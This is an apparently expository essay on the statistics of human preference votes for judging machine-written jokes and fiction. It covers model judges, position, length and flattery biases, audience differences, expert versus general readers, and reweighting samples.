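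Many humour studies would not qualify. An alpha of 0.2 corresponds to about 72% of people preferring the favourite in every pair. The HaHackathon funniness ratings had an alpha of 0.124, and the three students in *HumorGen* had a kappa of about 0.09.

Passing also shows only that the model can stand in for one rater, not for a panel of nine, whose majority is more reliable than any one member. Asking the same model nine times doesn't create such a panel, because its preferences are the same each time.

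### Correcting a model with human votes

A model judge can be useful even if it is biased, provided that people vote on a random sample of the same pairs. Statisticians have developed several ways to combine the two. A simple one is

corrected win rate = human rate on the sample + λ × (model rate on all pairs − model rate on the sample)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the model counts. Suppose a model judge gives system X 62% of 5,000 pairs and 61% of a random 300, while people, voting once on each of the 300, give X 54%. With λ = 1, the corrected win rate is 55%. The model's bias towards X cancels because it affects both of the model's figures. This wouldn't work with the 60 pairs in *HumorGen* or the 90 in *HumorRank*, because the researchers didn't draw them at random.

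The savings are small when people disagree a lot. If the model matches 65% of single human votes, using λ = 1 gives a less precise answer than ignoring the model. The best λ is about 0.3, and it saves only about 9% of the human votes. A model that matched 80% of votes would save about 36%, but no model can match that many on close pairs. With one vote per pair, the largest possible saving equals kappa, with votes recorded as "X" or "Y", which was 16% in the earlier example of a 55% win rate. The rest of the error comes from which people happen to vote, which no judge can predict.

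A judge may save more by helping the researcher choose which systems people compare. Both *HumorRank* judges put the same two systems at the top and the same two at the bottom. People could vote mainly on the ten match-ups among the five systems in between. At 780 votes each, those would cost about $1,540, compared with $5,550 for all 36 match-ups. A smaller number of votes on the other match-ups would show whether people agree with the judges about the top and bottom.

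## Biases in the votes and whose taste they record

Honest, attentive raters can still produce a misleading result if their votes are biased. Collecting more votes reduces the random error that comes from who happens to vote and on which pairs, but it doesn't reduce bias, which pushes the votes in the same direction each time.

Suppose the target population consists of two groups of equal size. In one, 70% of people prefer joke A to joke B, and in the other, 70% prefer B, so the population is evenly split. If a researcher recruits raters on a website where 80% of them belong to the first group, A's expected share of the votes is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%.

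If half of people prefer text A but a bias raises its expected share of the votes to 62%, A will win the majority 72% of the time with five raters, 87% with 21 and over 99% with 101. With 1,000 votes, the researcher would report that 62% of people prefer A, give or take three points. After about 16 votes the standard error is smaller than the 12-point bias, and further votes mostly make the researcher more confident in the wrong figure.

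Bias distorts a comparison of systems only if it favours one of them. For example, voters' preference for long jokes doesn't distort the result when both systems write jokes of the same length.

### Left and right

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a collection of votes on chatbot answers, raters favoured the answer they saw second by about five percentage points. People may remember the later answer better, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers, which would not be a bias. The gap is far smaller than the 25% to 75% reported for early model judges. Fettach and colleagues checked their joke-picking models for the same bias.

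Showing raters the same pairs in both orders helps distinguish order bias from guessing. For *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), people judged 15 pairs and the same 15 with the positions reversed. A rater who picks the left text both times has chosen a different text each time, which could be a guess if the pair is close. These contradictory votes indicate order bias only if they favour one side more than the other.

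In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes from compar:IA, a public arena run by the French government. The answer in position A won 49.94% of them. They call this consistent with the dataset's balanced construction, so the near-even split may partly reflect how the organisers assembled the data.

The remedy for position bias is to randomize the order of the two jokes separately for each rater. If the researcher randomizes it only once per pair, all five raters see the same joke on the right. If the right side gets five percentage points more of the votes than the left, that joke would win 55% of majority labels on pairs where raters are otherwise evenly divided. Over hundreds of pairs, the bias averages out of the win rate, but the errors in individual labels remain.

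### Length and formatting

In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a chatbot, and people at a language-model conference and online voted between the chatbots' answers. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

Some of that preference was probably reasonable. One chatbot's typical answer was only 61 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so a longer answer may have been more complete. The French votes fit this explanation. Among shorter answers, a length advantage of one standard deviation raised the odds of winning by 44.6%, enough to turn an even chance of winning into 59%. Among longer answers, it raised the odds by only 6.3%, which turns an even chance into about 51.5%.

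Bold type had a small effect. After accounting for length, other formatting and language, Zilinskas and colleagues found that one standard deviation more bold type raised the odds of winning by 11.0%, which turns a 50% chance into about 52.6%. The effect nearly disappeared in conversations that went beyond one question. People who read more may rely less on appearance, but users chose whether to continue, so other differences between the two groups could explain it.

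Leaderboards often adjust for such features by adding them to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b + γd)))

Here a and b are the ratings, d is the difference in a feature such as length, measured in standard deviations, and γ is how much voters reward that feature. The model estimates γ and the ratings together from the same votes.

Suppose system X wins 60% of votes against system Y, a rating gap of 0.41, and its texts are typically one standard deviation longer. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, γ for length was 0.17. Adjusting for length with that estimate would reduce the gap to 0.24, so X would win 56% of votes between texts of equal length. In the second round, γ was 0.39, which would leave X with almost exactly 50%. The two estimates are uncertain enough that chance could explain the difference between them, but the choice between them determines whether X still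 has a lead.

Adjusting the scores can also reorder a ranking. A reference chatbot from the chipmaker NVIDIA led the best agent-trained one by 1182 to 1161, but the two were level after Huang and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting. In the French arena, adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. But the adjusted ranking didn't match outside tests of ability any better than the raw one, so Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both.

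But adjusting for length also removes credit for length that makes a text better, such as a proper ending to a story. An experiment in which raters compare texts with the same content but different formatting would show how much of the effect is bias. With jokes, it's easier to prevent the problem by showing every joke in the same plain type and setting a word limit, as MWAHAHA did.

Not every study finds a preference for length. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* describes a project in which people talk to two anonymous chatbots about anything they like and then compare them. The more verbose chatbot won slightly less often. But a language model scored the verbosity, so the scores may reflect padding more than word count.

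*compar:IA* (2026), by the arena's own team, adds that a faster answer may seem more reliable and that some visitors may not read both answers. Researchers can remove the effect of speed by generating all the texts beforehand and showing the two in each pair at the same time.

### Confidence and flattery

An early experiment showed that a confident tone can hide mistakes from raters. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or assertively. One group of crowdworkers scored the answers for quality, a second looked for errors, and a third rated how assertive the answers were. The quality and assertiveness ratings had a correlation of 0.68. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did in their own careful check, and missed more of them in assertive answers.

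First impressions also affected raters' judgements of other qualities. When Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers an answer to the wrong question, the crowdworkers marked it down for factual errors as well as for irrelevance, although they had been told to judge the facts separately. Clear instructions, examples and training may reduce this effect, but for factual texts it's safer to have someone check the claims against sources.

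In HUMAINE, the more flattering chatbot had 1.33 times the odds of winning for each standard deviation of extra flattery, so a difference of one standard deviation would turn an even match into 57 to 43. Accounting for which models were competing reduced the figure to 1.12, or about 53 to 47. Given this drop, the more flattering models must have tended to be stronger. Prolific attributes the drop to weak models that happen to flatter, but those would have pulled the first figure down. Chatbots that expressed appropriate doubt did slightly worse than overconfident ones.

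These figures come from requests for help and information, so they may not apply to jokes, which rarely contain facts to check. A joke can still flatter its audience, for instance by mocking people they already dislike. A researcher who suspects this can recruit both raters who dislike the people being mocked and raters who side with them, then compare the two groups' votes.

### Knowing who wrote a text

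Hiding the source prevents raters from voting for or against a text because a machine wrote it, but the size of that effect is uncertain. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) did not tell readers who had written each text, and they call the effect of a label an open question. A researcher could measure it by showing the same pairs to two random groups, revealing the true sources to only one, and comparing their votes.

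Learning a text's source can unsettle people. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, interviewed 21 trained writers after telling them that a machine had written texts they preferred. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good machine writing from human writing, and some questioned their own standards. The interviews don't show how many would have voted differently had they known the source.

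Even when the label is hidden, the text can contain clues to its source. In the 2025 study, trained writers were less likely to choose texts that a detection program more confidently identified as AI-written. Clichés accounted for about 16% of that link. The writers may have recognised the texts as AI-written and marked them down, or they may just dislike clichés. Asking raters to guess the source after they vote would help to distinguish these explanations.

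Visible popularity can also influence raters. In *Oogiri-Master*, Murakami, Kamigaito and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier humour datasets for letting raters see how popular an answer was while they judged it. Researchers who reuse jokes from social media should remove the like counts.

### The best human jokes against average machine jokes

An editor or an audience has often already selected the human jokes in these comparisons. Suppose people and a machine write equally good jokes on average, with the same spread of quality, and raters always recognise the better joke. If the researcher compares the best of ten human jokes with one random machine joke, the human joke wins ten times out of eleven, because each of the eleven jokes is equally likely to be the best. If the researcher instead compares the best of 50 machine jokes with one random human joke, the machine joke wins 98% of the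 time.

The choice of human writers matters as much. PsyPost's *AI outshines humans in humor* describes an early study in which 105 Mechanical Turk workers and ChatGPT 3.5 wrote jokes for the same prompts. A separate group of 200 people found ChatGPT's jokes funnier. Sakabe and colleagues compared newer models with ranked answers from players of the Japanese game Oogiri and placed the models between low-ranked and mid-ranked humans. The studies also differed in language and task, but a model that beats people who don't write jokes can still lose to people who do.

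To make the comparison fair, researchers should give both sides the same number of attempts and have the same person or program select the entries. They can also include several levels of human writing, as Sakabe and colleagues did, and report the results against each level.

### Three collections of votes on jokes

Even without these biases, votes record the taste of particular people. Tikhonov and Ivanov trained preference models on three collections of jokes, and their results seem to show how much audiences differ. The table shows how often each model matched the labels in each collection.

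| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on recruited raters | Tested on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Recruited raters | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

The Reddit model's fall from 83% to about 50% must have some cause besides different tastes. If Reddit users and the recruited raters had unrelated tastes, a model trained on either group would have failed on the other. But the model trained on recruited raters matched 72% of Reddit's labels, more than it matched in its own collection.

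The collections also contain different kinds of jokes. Reddit's came from a forum, the recruited raters judged a mixture of human and machine-written jokes collected for *Humor Mechanics* (Tikhonov and Shtykovskiy, 2024), and Humor Arena used only one-liners written by models. A program trained on forum jokes may have learned little about choosing between two machine-written jokes.

The collections also differ in how their jokes were labelled. Reddit's upvotes and downvotes partly reflect how visible a joke was, whereas raters for the other collections compared jokes directly. Either joke type or labelling could explain the lopsided results, and the data can't separate the two because Reddit differs from the other collections in both.

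A better test would show Reddit users and recruited raters the same pairs, perhaps half from Reddit and half from models, with the same voting form. If the two groups mostly agreed, the fall would be due to the jokes or the labels.

The model judge from the same study matched 41%, 32% and 37% of the labels, which is worse than chance, so it does not help here. If those figures reflect real choices, reversing every choice would give 59%, 68% and 63%, and the 68% would beat the model trained on the recruited raters' own votes. If the scoring instead counted unusable answers as wrong, the figures are a poor measure of the model's taste. Either way, the gap between this judge and the trained models overstates what training achieved.

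### What demographics explain

In HUMAINE, by contrast, audiences seem to differ very little. It covers 50,769 decisive votes between 51 chatbots, cast by people from a pool of 23,707 in the United Kingdom and the United States. According to Prolific, age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge. Prolific sells access to raters, so it has a commercial interest in what researchers believe they need to know about raters.

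The 1% figure applies to how people reach a decision, such as whether they weigh trust or style more heavily, and not directly to which chatbot they choose. But even if demographics explained only 1% of the variance in choices, groups could still differ enough to matter. Suppose two groups of equal size choose system X 55% and 45% of the time. Each group's rate is 0.05 from the overall average of 0.5, so the difference between groups contributes 0.05², or 0.0025, to the variance of a vote. That is 1% of the total variance of 0.25.

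Knowing a rater's group would therefore barely help predict their vote, yet the two groups would have different winners. If 80% of the raters came from the first group, X would get 53% of the votes, a lead of about 21 points on the chess-style scale, even though the whole population is evenly divided. Prolific reports an effect of this kind in its own rankings, where DeepSeek's models and the leading Qwen model rank three to four places higher in the United States than in the United Kingdom.

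Average differences in humour ratings are similarly small. *Don't Take it Personally* compared ratings from 1,821 Americans and found that men gave the higher average funniness rating on 53% of texts and women on most of the rest. Raters aged 56 to 70 were the most likely to say they didn't get a joke. The link between finding a joke offensive and finding it less funny was stronger among women and older people, so jokes that mock particular groups would probably divide raters more than puns would.

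People with similar tastes may have little else in common. *Who Laughs with Whom?* (Murakami, Kamigaito and colleagues, 2026) grouped Oogiri voters by their voting records and estimated what each group valued in a joke. *Humor in Word Embeddings* (2019) sorted people into five groups by the single words they found funny. Two of the groups differed significantly from the rest in age and two in gender, so demographics were related to taste but were a poor substitute for measuring it.

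HUMAINE's other main result is that its programs could predict only about 66% of individual choices. Adding a rater's own past reasoning improved this by about one percentage point. If the favourite in every pair had a 66% preference share, 66% would be the best possible score. But the shares can't be estimated from the data, because each person had their own conversations with the chatbots and nobody else voted on the same pair. Prolific says it would have to ask the same people the same questions twice to learn whether the other 34% reflects stable tastes or people changing their minds.

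Prolific also found that one underlying factor explains 65% of the variance in people's answers to five rating questions, and it thinks the match with 66% is probably not a coincidence. The match is weak support, because the 65% is a share of variance and the 66% is a share of correct predictions, which measure different things.

The results from HUMAINE and Humor Arena can therefore both be true. HUMAINE compared people of different ages and backgrounds who joined the same platform, used the same form and judged chatbots. Tikhonov and Ivanov compared collections with different jokes and, in Reddit's case, a different way of making labels. Small demographic differences within one pool of raters don't show that its votes would agree with those of another pool judging another kind of text.

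### Expert and general readers

Training in writing can divide readers much more than age or country does. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked writers from leading American creative writing programmes, and three language models from 2024, to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. The judges were 28 of these writers, who did not judge their own passages, and 516 college-educated general readers from Prolific. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on that author's books.

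The study reports its results as odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than they were. An odds ratio of 8.16 corresponds to choosing the AI passage 74% of the time, because the odds of choosing the AI passage (0.74/0.26) divided by the odds of choosing the human passage (0.26/0.74) is about 8. The table shows the results as percentages. I calculated the percentages for the ordinary models from their odds ratios.

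| AI passage and question | Trained writers chose AI | General readers chose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, better written | 27% | 57% |
| Ordinary model, closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned model, better written | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned model, closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

For the ordinary models, the two groups of judges reached opposite verdicts on quality, and more votes from either group would only have made the disagreement clearer. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages, general readers by a wider margin.

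In the companion study by Chakrabarty and Dhillon, experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning. That is 124 of the 150 pairs, so the figure probably counts the majority label of three experts on each pair. Only about 73% of the individual votes favoured the human text.

Experts agree with each other more than general readers do, which is one argument for using them, but a larger group of general readers can be about as reliable. On the quality of the ordinary models' passages, the experts' kappa was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for general readers. Three experts and 19 general readers judged each of these pairs. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average vote has a reliability of about 0.68 for the three experts and 0.62 for the 19 general readers. The cost may also have been similar. Experts received $7.50 per comparison, so three cost $22.50. General readers earned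 about $15 an hour, so 19 would cost about $24 before fees if each comparison took five minutes.

A better argument for the experts' standard is that experts notice more. In their written explanations, they discussed narrative voice, imagery and how convincingly a passage conveyed a character's inner life. General readers more often mentioned flow and clarity. A literary magazine editor or a writing teacher has good reason to prefer the experts' standard.

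These experts were also judging work by people with the same training, so they may have favoured the habits their programmes teach. Agreement among experts also doesn't mean they know what others like. For example, the *New Yorker* caption experts agreed with one another more than with the crowd.

General readers are the audience for most books, jokes and stories, so their votes are more relevant than an expert's to whether machine-written fiction could compete with human fiction for sales. But the participants were paid to read short passages once, and someone who likes a short passage may not want to read 300 pages in the same style.

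Even with a very large crowd, researchers still need to choose an audience. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI text. With that many people, random sampling error is only about a third of a percentage point. But the result describes only the preferences of people who chose to take a newspaper quiz, for passages the newspaper selected.

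### Choosing the audience and correcting the sample

The researcher should decide whose preferences the votes are meant to describe before recruiting anyone. "People" is too vague, but with a definition like "adults in Britain who read a news website at least once a week", the researcher knows whom to recruit and readers know how far the result applies. Open voting makes this difficult. For example, the mixture of paid raters and internet volunteers in MWAHAHA does not clearly represent any larger population, and it could change with each surge of visitors.

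Quotas set how many raters come from each group. SemEval (2021) describes a balanced set of age groups for HaHackathon, with equal numbers of raters aged 18 to 25, 26 to 40, 41 to 55 and 56 to 70. Equal groups work well for comparing age groups but don't represent all adults, because the youngest group covers only eight years of age and the others cover 15 each. The youngest group supplied a quarter of the raters, but would make up about 15% of people aged 18 to 70 if every age were equally common.

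Reweighting corrects such imbalances after the vote. In the example at the start of this section, the first group supplied 80% of the votes but makes up half the population, so each of its votes gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each vote from the second group gets 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. A's share then falls from 62% to the correct 50%. The weighted result is less precise, because it depends heavily on the small number of votes from the second group. A thousand votes weighted this way give about the same precision as 640 from a balanced sample.

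The correction works only if the researcher knows which group each rater belongs to and how large the groups are in the population. Suppose the groups are fans of puns and fans of dark humour, and each is equally common at every age. Weighting the votes by age would then leave A's share at 62%. A researcher could detect this problem by having every rater vote on a few extra pairs that each contain a pun and a dark joke. Correcting it would require the same votes from a random sample of the target population, since no census records how many people like puns. Weighting also cannot correct for a group that is missing from the sample.

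Reporting results by group avoids combining different tastes into one number. In the opening example, the researcher would report that one group prefers A by 70 to 30 and the other prefers B by the same margin, which is more useful to an editor than an even split. But detecting a five-point difference between two equal groups takes about 3,100 votes, four times as many as detecting that a system with a 55% win rate is ahead. Researchers should also choose the groups in advance, because if they compare 20 groups with everyone else, about one will appear to differ by chance.
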